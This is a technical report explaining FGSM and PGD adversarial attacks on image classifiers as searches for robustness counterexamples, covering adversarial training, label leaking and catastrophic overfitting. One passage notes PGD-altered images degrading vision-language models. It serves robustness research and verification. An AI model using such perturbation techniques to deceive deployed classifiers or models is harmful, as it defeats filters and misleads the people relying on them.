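# Fast gradient sign and projected gradient descent attacks as searches for counterexamples and necessary features in classifiers

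## Classifiers, perturbation sets and counterexamples

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) start from an input, such as a photograph, and search for a small change that makes a classifier give a different label. Both use the classifier's gradients to choose which way to change each pixel. Most of the literature calls them attacks, since a spammer could use them to get past a filter. They are also searches for a counterexample to the claim that small changes don't affect the label. In formal explanation, a successful search can show that the label is guaranteed only if some feature of the input keeps its value.

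Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the paper that introduced FGSM. They took a picture that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and shifted its pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The result looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

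A year earlier Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had found such inputs in deep networks and named them "adversarial examples". With a slower search than FGSM they altered randomly chosen photographs, all correctly labelled, until the network AlexNet labelled every one "ostrich". They also checked that the effect was not mere sensitivity to noise. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel was enough to make one small network wrong on every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused that network no errors at all, and noise of size 0.3 caused 5%. So these inputs are easy to miss by random sampling, which is why the searches in this field need a direction to follow. (The interest in fooling classifiers is older than 2013. Lecture slides from UMBC, the University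 of Maryland, Baltimore County, list Biggio and colleagues from the same year, and related work going back to 2004.)

### Scores, margin and loss

In this report, a classifier is a function that takes an input x, a list of n numbers such as pixel values, and returns one score for each of k classes. We write s(x, i) for the score of class i. The label is the class with the highest score. In a neural network, these scores are called logits, and a final function, the softmax, converts them into confidences by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the confidences are positive and sum to one. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the logits alone determine the label.

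Let c be the label at the original input x. The margin at some other input x′ is the score of c minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x′) = s(x′, c) − max over i ≠ c of s(x′, i)

A positive margin means that the classifier outputs c, a negative margin means that another class has a higher logit, and zero means a tie. The published confidences give rough values for the panda's margins, because the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two confidences. For the original picture, no other class can have had more than 42.3%, so the margin was at least 0.3. For the altered picture, "panda" had at most 0.7% and "gibbon" had 99.3%, so the margin was about −5 or lower.

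Attacks usually work with a different quantity, the loss, which training is meant to minimize. For classifiers it is most often the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct class, c. The panda's loss rose from 0.55 to about 5 or more. The loss generally rises as the margin falls, and with only two classes either one determines the other exactly. With more classes, this is no longer true. A loss below log 2, about 0.69, means that c has more than half of the total confidence and is therefore still the top class. With k classes, a loss above log k means that c has less than an equal share, so some other class has higher confidence. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind the panda example, has 1,000 classes, so log k is about 6.9. A loss between 0.69 and 6.9 does not determine the label, so after an attack raises the loss, it is still necessary to check which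 class has the highest confidence.

Finally, the attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Training adjusts the network's parameters while the inputs stay fixed, whereas an attack fixes the parameters and optimises over the input, as Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. The gradient is a list of n numbers, one per input value, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, it has 784 entries.

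One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to compute every entry of the gradient. The forward pass computes the output of each layer in turn and then the loss. The backward pass starts at the loss and applies the chain rule layer by layer back to the input. Nudging the pixels individually would instead take 784 separate evaluations. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) attributes FGSM's speed to its needing only one backward pass. The gradient describes the slope at a single point, and how far that slope remains a good guide as the input moves away depends on the network.

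### Which changes count as allowed

"Small change" needs a definition before anyone can search for one or prove that none exists. The perturbation set of an input x contains all the allowed changed inputs, usually every input within some distance ε of x. Two measures of distance matter here.

The maximum norm measures the largest change to any single value, so its perturbation set is a box in which each pixel may change independently by up to ε in either direction. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so its perturbation set is a ball, and a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. The same ε allows much larger changes under the maximum norm, so a robustness figure can't be interpreted without knowing which norm was used. On MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, a maximum-norm box with ε = 0.25 contains changes of Euclidean length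 up to 7 (0.25 times the square root of 784). A Euclidean ball of radius 0.25 allows a change of 0.25 to a single pixel, or of about 0.009 to every pixel.

Both norms are meant to approximate whether two images look the same to a person, but neither does so very well. A small rotation, for example, barely alters what a picture shows but can change many pixels by a lot. Carlini and Wagner (2016) say in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no distance measures human perception perfectly, and they do not judge which is best.

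A perturbed input must also be a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, or between 0 and 255 in an 8-bit file. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the usual way to ensure this, clipping, which moves each out-of-range value to the nearest limit. With ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, a black pixel at 0 can rise to at most 0.25, and a grey pixel at 0.5 can move between 0.25 and 0.75.

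The perturbation set can also be restricted to 8-bit images, which an ordinary image file can store. This would have excluded the perturbed panda image. Goodfellow notes in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the perturbation changed the 32-bit numbers fed to the network but was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture. Adversarial examples also exist among 8-bit images, however. Carlini and Wagner could make another ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

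The perturbation set can also be restricted by holding some features (here, pixels) at their original values and letting only the others vary within their usual limits. Under the maximum norm, this is the same box with some of its sides shrunk to zero width. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) defines explanations using this restricted set. The fixed features explain the label if no allowed change to the free ones can alter it.

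### Local robustness as a minimisation problem

A classifier is locally robust at x if the margin is positive at every input in the perturbation set of x. This property concerns only x and the inputs around it, so it has to be established separately for each image in a test set. A counterexample is an input in the perturbation set with a negative margin. One counterexample disproves local robustness at x, and anyone can verify it by confirming that the input is in the set and running the classifier on it once.

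In principle a single number decides the matter. Take the minimum of the margin over the whole perturbation set. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, state the equivalence: the classifier is robust there exactly when this minimum is positive. If the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, write the problem out for one rival class at a time, minimising the original class's score minus the rival's, subject to the ε limit and the equations of every layer. (Signs vary in this literature. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) subtracts the other way round, so there an input is robust when the maximum is below zero.)

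The minimum is hard to find because neural networks are generally neither affine nor convex functions of their input. If the scores were affine, meaning weighted sums of the inputs plus a constant, finding it would be easy. Minimising a convex function over a box is also manageable, because every local minimum is a global one, so a downhill search cannot get stuck at a worse point.

A toy network from Marzari and colleagues is small enough to check this by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and a single output f that plays the part of the margin. Its units are ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Written out:

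a = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂)

b = max(0, −3x₁ + 4x₂)

f = −2·max(0, 4a − 2b) + max(0, 2a + b)

The original input is (0, 1), where a = 1, b = 4 and f = 6. With ε = 2 under the maximum norm, x₁ may range from −2 to 2 and x₂ from −1 to 3. Marzari and colleagues solved the problem exactly and found a minimum of −33. The network reaches this minimum at (2, 1.5), where a = 5.5, b = 0 and f = −44 + 11. So the network is not robust at (0, 1), and (2, 1.5) is a counterexample.

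Near the original input (0, 1), f equals x₁ + 6x₂. Extending that formula to (2, 1.5) gives 11, but the actual value of f there is 44 lower. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so f is not convex. As a result, moving downhill from (0, 1) lowers both inputs, even though both are higher at the minimum. Around (0, −1), a and b are both zero, so the output is constant at 0 and the gradient is zero, which gives a gradient-based search no direction to follow.

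The bends come from the ReLUs. As long as each unit stays on or stays off, f is affine, and finding its minimum is a routine linear program. Four ReLUs allow at most 16 on-off patterns, which a computer can check one by one. But each additional unit that can switch within the perturbation set may double the count, and 100 such units could allow about 10³⁰ patterns. Other methods are far faster than checking every pattern on many networks, but the exact problem is NP-hard (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026), so there is little hope of an algorithm that stays fast on all networks as they grow.

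Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the gradient attacks FGSM and PGD as approximate ways of maximising the loss over the perturbation set. They call this problem "highly non-concave", the maximisation counterpart of non-convexity. An attack returns the highest-loss point it reached, which may not be the highest-loss point in the set. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) contrasts heuristic attacks, which may miss a counterexample that exists, with exact search, which either finds one or proves that there is none.

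### Test errors and changed classes

A counterexample differs from an ordinary test error, which is an input that the classifier gets wrong with no perturbation. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attack that can aim for any wrong class needs no perturbation in the other 20% of cases. Counting those cases as successful attacks would mix up test errors with failures of local robustness. A classifier can be wrong at an input and still be locally robust there, in the sense used here, if it labels a cat "dog" throughout the perturbation set. Szegedy and colleagues started from correctly classified images, which keeps the two faults apart.

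A perturbation that changes the label may also change the true class. The margin depends only on the classifier's scores, so a search would accept a 3 that had been redrawn as an 8. The choice of ε excludes this, on the assumption that every image within that distance of a 3 is still a 3. The assumption is safe for the panda. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it for MNIST at ε = 0.25, arguing that people read the altered digits without difficulty. It fails at ε = 0.5, because a uniform grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is then within ε of every image. The classifier can give that grey image only one label, so no classifier that labels a 3 and an 8 correctly can be locally robust at both.

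There is less evidence about perturbations between those sizes. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018) reports that perturbed images optimised against more models or viewpoints "sometimes appear more meaningful to humans", and shows a picture of a cat altered so that models label it "dog". If people also see a dog in the altered picture, it is still a counterexample by the definition above, but the classifier may not have made a mistake.

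## The fast gradient sign method

FGSM replaces the loss with a linear approximation, for which the most damaging allowed change is easy to find. Let g be the gradient of the loss L at the original input x, with entries gᵢ, and let δ be the change to the input. For small changes,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The maximum-norm box lets each δᵢ take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the other pixels do. The sum is therefore largest when every term is largest, and the term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Doing this for every pixel gives the attack:

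x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The function sign(g) replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by ε, however small its gradient is. Under the linear approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. If the result is then clipped to valid pixel values, it still maximizes the linear approximation among valid images whose pixels are each within ε of the original, because the limits on each pixel are independent of the others.

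The attack needs one forward and backward pass to compute the gradient, then only one more forward pass, on x′, to check whether the label has changed.

Under the Euclidean norm the pixels do compete, and the best change is the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε:

x′ = x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂

The predicted rise is then ε times ‖g‖₂, the Euclidean length of g. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as "Fast Gradient L2", next to one that divides by the largest entry of the gradient. The second variant stays inside the maximum-norm box, but only the pixels with the steepest gradient move by the full ε, so it usually leaves unused much of the allowed change that FGSM uses. Another variant takes the raw gradient without rescaling it. As *Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes, nothing limits the change to any one pixel in this case, so the result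 may fall outside the perturbation set and not count as a counterexample.

A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong class t. It lowers the loss for t, so the sign in front of the step flips:

x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of the loss for class t)

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, choose t at random or use the class in which the network has the least confidence. Any wrong label disproves local robustness, so a search can also try the other classes in turn, which takes one more backward pass for each.

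### Linear classifiers with two classes

FGSM is exact for a two-class classifier with affine scores. The margin is m(x) = w·x + b, where w is the difference between the two classes' weights, so a change δ alters the margin by w·δ. Inside the box, w·δ can't go below −ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's entries, and the change −ε·sign(w) reaches that limit.

FGSM takes exactly this step. With two classes the cross-entropy equals log(1 + e^(−m)), which falls as the margin rises, so its gradient is w times a negative number and the sign of the gradient is −sign(w). The attack therefore lands on the true minimum of the margin, and the classifier is locally robust at x exactly when m(x) is greater than ε‖w‖₁. Here a failed attack is a proof. (The argument ignores clipping, which makes the available fall smaller but leaves the attack exact.)

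With three or more classes, the method is no longer guaranteed to be exact, even if every score is affine. The gradient of the cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the directions that favour each incorrect class, and the sign of that sum may not be the best step towards any of them. The method becomes exact again if it takes a separate step for each incorrect class, using the gradient of the score difference instead of the gradient of the loss.

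Suppose a linear classifier for 784-pixel images has weights that are all +0.01 or −0.01, and an image has a margin of 0.5. The image's pixels are far enough from 0 and 1 that clipping does not matter. With ε = 0.1, FGSM changes every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the margin. Each change lowers the margin by only 0.001, but together they lower it by 0.784, to −0.284, and the label flips.

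If the direction of each pixel's change is random instead, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.001 × √784 = 0.028. Flipping the label requires lowering the margin by more than 0.5, or about 18 standard deviations, so at least 643 of the 784 signs would have to be right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, puts the chance of that below 10⁻⁶⁹. Random search would therefore never find this counterexample in practice, although FGSM finds it with one gradient.

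### The 2014 experiments and the linearity explanation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* includes a test on a linear two-class model, a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original MNIST images and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25. On all ten digits, with the same ε, a linear softmax classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the perturbed images. A maxout network, a deep network whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network mislabelled 87.15% at ε = 0.1. (That ε refers to rescaled pixel values, so it isn't comparable with an ε on the 0-to-1 scale.)

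None of these networks had any defence, but FGSM was still less effective on larger images. Kurakin and colleagues found that it raised an undefended ImageNet network's error rate from about 22% to between 63% and 69%, for ε between 2 and 32 on the 0-to-255 scale.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had attributed them to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. ReLU and maxout units are linear over large regions, which makes them easy to train, and in a linear model with many inputs, many tiny input changes can add up to a large change in the output. Besides the success of FGSM, they offered several other pieces of evidence. As they increased ε along the FGSM direction for one MNIST image, the logits of a maxout network were nearly piecewise linear, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range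 of ε. When a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both mislabelled an image built to fool the maxout network, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity doesn't account for all of the mistakes that networks share.

The main objection is that FGSM can succeed on a network that is far from linear, since its step only has to lower the margin enough to change the prediction. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, compared one-step and multi-step perturbations on an undefended ImageNet network, Inception v3. If the loss were linear across the box, the two perturbations would have a cosine similarity of 1, but the average was 0.13. The single step reached only about 19% of the loss that the multi-step attack reached. A cosine of 0.13 is still far above what two random directions would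 give in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, so the gradient is informative even though it doesn't describe the loss across the whole box.

The argument from dimension is also incomplete, because whether counterexamples exist depends on how ε‖w‖₁ compares with the margin, and adding inputs need not change either quantity. Suppose we replace each pixel in the numerical example with four copies, each with a quarter of the original weight. The classifier now has 3,136 inputs, but the margin is still 0.5 and FGSM still lowers it by 0.784. Only the effect of random signs changes. Its standard deviation halves to 0.014, which shows why random sampling misses counterexamples in high dimensions.

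### Overshooting

FGSM computes the gradient once, at x, and then takes the largest step the box allows. If the loss is curved, it may rise and then fall along that step, so the attack can pass a counterexample and end at an input that still gets the original label. Except when there is clipping or a zero gradient entry, the attack also ends at a corner of the box, but the lowest margin may lie elsewhere, as it does at (2, 1.5) in the toy network.

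Results from Kurakin and colleagues show one-step attacks missing misclassified inputs in this way. They attacked an undefended Inception v3 with one step towards the least likely class. Accuracy was 30.8% at ε = 2, 27.2% at both ε = 4 and ε = 8, and 29.5% at ε = 16. The box for ε = 16 contains the smaller boxes, so the share of images with no misclassified input in the box can't rise as ε grows. The larger step therefore missed an existing misclassified input for at least 2.3% of the images. Twenty small steps towards the least likely class reduced accuracy at ε = 16 to 0.7%.

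Tramèr and colleagues found that even a random first move helps. Their attack moves every pixel by ε/2 in a random direction, then uses the remaining ε/2 for a sign step based on the gradient at the new point, so it still needs only one gradient. On the undefended Inception v3 it raised the error rate from 69.6% to 80.0%, which suggests that the slope at a data point is often a poor guide to the loss further away.

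### Label leaking

Other failures appear when the classifier has trained on FGSM images. Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training data and recomputes the images as the parameters change. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM partly to make this fast enough to be practical. Training this way cut their maxout network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

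Kurakin and colleagues scaled the method up to ImageNet. Their network, trained on FGSM images, correctly classified 76.6% of the clean test images and 86.2% to 88.7% of the FGSM images, depending on ε. An attack that always found the worst point in the perturbation set could not raise accuracy, because the set contains the original image, so FGSM must have missed the worst point for some images.

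They explain this as the attack leaking the true label. FGSM needs a label to compute the loss, and they had given it the true one. A single step computed from that label produces a simple, predictable perturbation, so the network can learn during training to infer the label from it. They count a label as leaked when the network correctly classifies the image made with the true label but misclassifies a corresponding image made without it. A control supports this explanation. When they trained and tested with steps towards the least likely class, which don't use the true label, accuracy fell from 77.3% on clean images to between 72.0% and 73.4% on perturbed ones. The effect also disappeared when they tested with multi-step attacks.

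Label leaking had occurred earlier, but on a scale too small to notice. The adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014 leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000 test images, fewer than the errors the attack caused.

Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the network's predicted label in place of the true one. For an image that the network already labels correctly, the two labels are the same, so the perturbation is too. The substitution matters only for images that the network gets wrong, and a test of local robustness that starts from correctly labelled images avoids the paradox with either label. The network may still not be robust on those images, because it may be responding to the pattern that FGSM leaves.

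### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on FGSM images lowers the loss at one point of the box, x + ε·sign(g). The loss there can become low because the whole box is safe, which is the aim, or because the gradient at x no longer leads to the counterexamples that remain in the box. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum. It is one form of gradient masking, in which gradients don't lead to counterexamples that exist.

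They tested for it on an Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step attacks. With ε = 16/256, the error rate was 22.0% on clean images and 26.6% under the one-step attack. Adding the random first step raised it to 64.8%. Two gradient steps gave only 58.3%, so on this network a random first step was more effective than one that followed the gradient. One-step images computed on a different network, Inception v4, caused 36.3% errors, also more than those computed on the network itself. The average gradient was larger than on the undefended network (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss hadn't become flat around the data. But the cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations had fallen from 0.13 to 0.02.

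For some years researchers took this as a reason not to train with FGSM at all. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that small details of the step decide the outcome. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and attacked them with a strong version of PGD, 50 steps from each of 10 random starting points:

| Attack used in training | Step size | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
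|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random point in the box | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point in the box | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point in the box | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The FGSM runs took about 12 minutes each and the PGD run took 69. The failed networks were moderately robust at first. Then their accuracy under PGD dropped to zero within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), while they remained robust to FGSM. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting.

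They attribute the collapse to a lack of variety in the training perturbations. A step from the original image changes each pixel by −ε, 0 or ε. A step of 2ε from a random point, followed by a return to the box, also puts practically every pixel at its limit. The network then becomes robust only at those values. As evidence, they found that PGD perturbations lie in the interior of the box more often against a collapsed network than against a robust one. The random starting points also have to vary enough. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on their own randomised attack, which started from a more restricted set of points, and the network was over 90% accurate against that attack but 18.0% accurate against PGD.

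Wong and colleagues used an exact verifier on MNIST to check whether the successful networks were robust or only better at masking their gradients. At ε = 0.1, a network trained with random-start FGSM was 97.53% accurate under PGD, and the verifier proved 96.8% of the test images robust. A PGD-trained network had almost the same figures (97.66% and 96.7%). The robustness was therefore real, at least for small networks and this ε. The CIFAR-10 networks were too large for the verifier.

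Random starts do not reliably prevent catastrophic overfitting. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that random-start training also collapsed on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The final network was 80.80% accurate on clean images, 76.62% under FGSM and 0.00% under ten-step PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by more than 76 points.

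Later methods add more noise, adapt the step size or reuse earlier perturbations as starting points, as *SORA* (2026) describes, but *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes that many of these can still collapse. When they don't collapse, the best are competitive with PGD training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares over twenty methods under one protocol. The one-step method LIET kept 49.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, while PGD training with averaged weights kept 50.49% and took 2.7 times as long. These scores come from whichever checkpoint did best against ten-step PGD on validation images, so they don't show a collapse later in the run. This selection can also choose a checkpoint that is weak against stronger attacks. The method ELLE averaged 50.74% under ten-step PGD but 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard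 deviation of 25 points over three runs. The AutoAttack figures are consistent with two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%.

The collapse has no agreed explanation yet. Zhao and colleagues compare it to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network output a chosen label. On their account, the network comes to rely on a class-specific pattern in the FGSM perturbation, which is close to the mechanism behind label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all of the features that several classes share. This finding describes the damage well but doesn't explain what causes it.

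*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines why training fails to correct the problem. Pan repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and saved the network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Pan then moved the parameters in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed values. Along this line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Since training adjusts the parameters only to reduce this loss, almost nothing pulled them back.

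His remedy is to reset the parameters to their running average whenever accuracy on PGD-attacked validation images drops. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs of a specially designed one-step method collapsed without this reset, and no run of the method collapsed with it. The remedy fails with plain FGSM training because the running average drifts too. These results come from one single-author preprint, and the formal part of its argument is only sketched.

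Detecting a collapse takes little computation. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on a single batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy fell suddenly. This gave them a network with 38.86% accuracy under PGD from a run that otherwise ended at zero. The check needs enough steps, because in Pan's experiment accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% during the collapse.

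## Projected gradient descent

PGD replaces FGSM's single large step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient after each, so it can change direction when the loss curves. The small steps could add up to more than the allowed change, so PGD also moves the input back into the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. (Despite the name, it climbs the loss, which is the same as descending the loss's negative.)

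For an input x with label c, the maximum-norm version with step size α goes as follows:

1. Choose a starting point, usually at random in the perturbation set.
2. Run the classifier on the current point. If the label isn't c, stop and return the point as a counterexample.
3. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current point and add α · sign(g), which moves each pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
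4. Project the result onto the perturbation set, which means replacing it with the nearest point of the set.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 for the chosen number of steps, then check the label of the last point.
6. If the run found no counterexample, restart from another random point, up to the chosen number of runs.

Line 3 is an FGSM step with α in place of ε. Mądry and colleagues used the sign because it makes the step size easier to choose. Under the Euclidean norm the step is α · g / ‖g‖₂.

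Projection is simple under the maximum norm because each pixel has its own limits. The lower limit is the larger of 0 and the original value minus ε, and the upper limit is the smaller of 1 and the original value plus ε. Clipping each pixel to these limits gives the nearest allowed point. For example, if ε = 0.25 and a pixel was originally 0.5, its upper limit is 0.75. If a step of 0.05 moves it from 0.72 to 0.77, clipping returns it to 0.75. Setting both limits to a feature's original value holds that feature fixed. Under the Euclidean norm, projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε and keeps its direction.

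The label check in line 2 saves computation and can change the result, because a run may enter a region of counterexamples and leave it again. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) points out that the PGD implementations in three common libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) don't make this check during the run. A run can instead store the worst point so far and return it at the end, as in the pseudo-code of *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019).

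The loop needs only a loss with a gradient, so it also works on models that aren't classifiers. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used it to alter images given to LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about images. The altered images reduced both models' accuracy, LLaVA's more than Llama's.

### Related attacks

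Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had introduced most of this loop in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), as the basic iterative method. It starts at the original image, changes each pixel by one level out of 255 per step, and clips after every step. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, enough to reach the edge of the box. PGD adds a random start, which is an on-off setting in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). It also adds restarts, which need the random start because a second run from the original image would repeat the first.

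Some versions of the basic method take T steps of size ε/T, which can't leave the box and so need no projection. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that PGD does need projection because it starts away from the centre and its step size isn't limited to ε/T. With steps of ε/T, however, a pixel that moves the wrong way even once can no longer reach the limit in the other direction.

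Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running total v of past gradients and take the sign of that total:

v ← μ · v + g / ‖g‖₁

x ← x + α · sign(v)

The factor μ sets how much of the old total remains at each step, and μ = 0 gives the basic iterative method again. Momentum is meant to steady the direction and carry the search past small bumps in the loss. On four undefended ImageNet networks, the versions with and without momentum both succeeded on at least 98.5% of the images, and their rates differed by at most 0.1 percentage points. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for a difference. Momentum helped much more with transfer to other networks. Images built on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 48.8% of the time with momentum and 22.8% without it. Better transfer matters to an attacker who can't compute the target's gradients, but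 much less to someone looking for counterexamples in a network they have.

Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label t, instead of searching within a fixed ε. They minimise

‖δ‖ + λ · f(x + δ)

where f is a function that is zero or negative exactly when the label is t. If λ is too small, the search barely changes the image, and if λ is too large, it ignores the size of the change. They therefore try 20 values of λ by binary search and take 10,000 steps for each, which comes to 200,000 gradients per image and target class. If the resulting perturbation is no larger than ε, it is a counterexample for that ε too. If it is larger, a smaller one may still exist, so the question stays open.

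### Step size

A classifier with one feature is enough to show how much depends on α. Suppose it has two classes and the margin is

m(x) = |x − 0.4| − 0.08

Two ReLUs can compute this function, because |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). The original input is 0, where the margin is 0.32. Since ε = 1, x may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Every point between 0.32 and 0.48 is a counterexample.

All three attacks below start at 0, where the margin falls as x increases. FGSM takes a full step of 1 to x = 1, where the margin has risen to 0.52, so the attack fails. PGD with a step of 0.1 moves to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, where the margins are 0.22, 0.12, 0.02 and −0.08, so it succeeds on the fourth step. PGD with a step of 0.25 moves to 0.25 and then 0.5, where the margins are 0.07 and 0.02, both still positive. The slope has changed sign at 0.5, so the next step returns to 0.25, and the search alternates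 between these two points forever.

A smaller step can fix this, but more steps of the same size can't. The counterexamples fill an interval of width 0.16, and a step shorter than that can't jump over it. Random starts also help. With a step of 0.25, a random start leads to a counterexample 64% of the time (0.16 divided by 0.25), so ten random starts would all miss about once in 27,000 attempts. The attack can also shorten its step during the run, as some later attacks do automatically.

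The example also shows why the label check matters. With a step of 0.15, PGD reaches 0.45 on the third step, which is a counterexample. A program that did not stop there would keep alternating between 0.45 and 0.30, and after ten steps it would return 0.30, which still has the original label.

Doldo and colleagues found such cycles in real networks. One run on a CIFAR-10 network began alternating between two perturbations after 845 steps, and another settled into a loop of four after 934. All the cycles they saw were on the boundary of the box, where projection repeatedly cancels part of a step, whereas the cycle in the one-feature example is in the interior. PGD with a fixed step makes no random choices after the start, so once it returns to an earlier point it must repeat itself, and stopping there gives the same result as running to the end. Stopping early reduced the total number of steps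 by 42% to 92% on five ImageNet networks, but by less than 2% on two of the four CIFAR-100 networks. A cycle from one start doesn't mean that the image is robust, as the one-feature example shows.

With very small steps, the search can stop at the top of a minor bump that a larger step would cross, and it may not move far enough. To reach any point of the box from any other, the number of steps times α has to be at least 2ε. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, so a pixel could move by at most 0.4 in a box up to 0.6 wide. This shortfall matters little for most MNIST pixels, because they are close to black or white and the limits at 0 and 1 cut their range to about 0.3.

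### Number of steps and restarts

A 10-step run needs 10 gradients, each with one forward and one backward pass, plus a final forward pass to check the last label. The earlier label checks need no extra passes because computing a gradient already includes a forward pass. A 100-step attack with 10 restarts (10 runs in all) needs up to 1,000 gradients and 10 extra forward passes. This is about 100 times the computation of the 10-step run and 1,000 times as many gradients as FGSM uses. For 10,000 test images, it could take 10 million gradients.

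PGD uses less computation than its maximum number of steps would require when it succeeds early on many images. Doldo and colleagues attacked twelve adversarially trained networks with up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4. On every network, half of the successful attacks succeeded within three steps, so almost all the computation goes to images on which the attack fails. However, some images are misclassified only after thousands of steps, and there is no way to tell in advance which ones.

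Results from Mądry and colleagues show what extra computation bought on an MNIST network trained against PGD, with ε = 0.3:

| Attack | Gradients per image, at most | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 run | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 run | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 2,000 | 89.3% |

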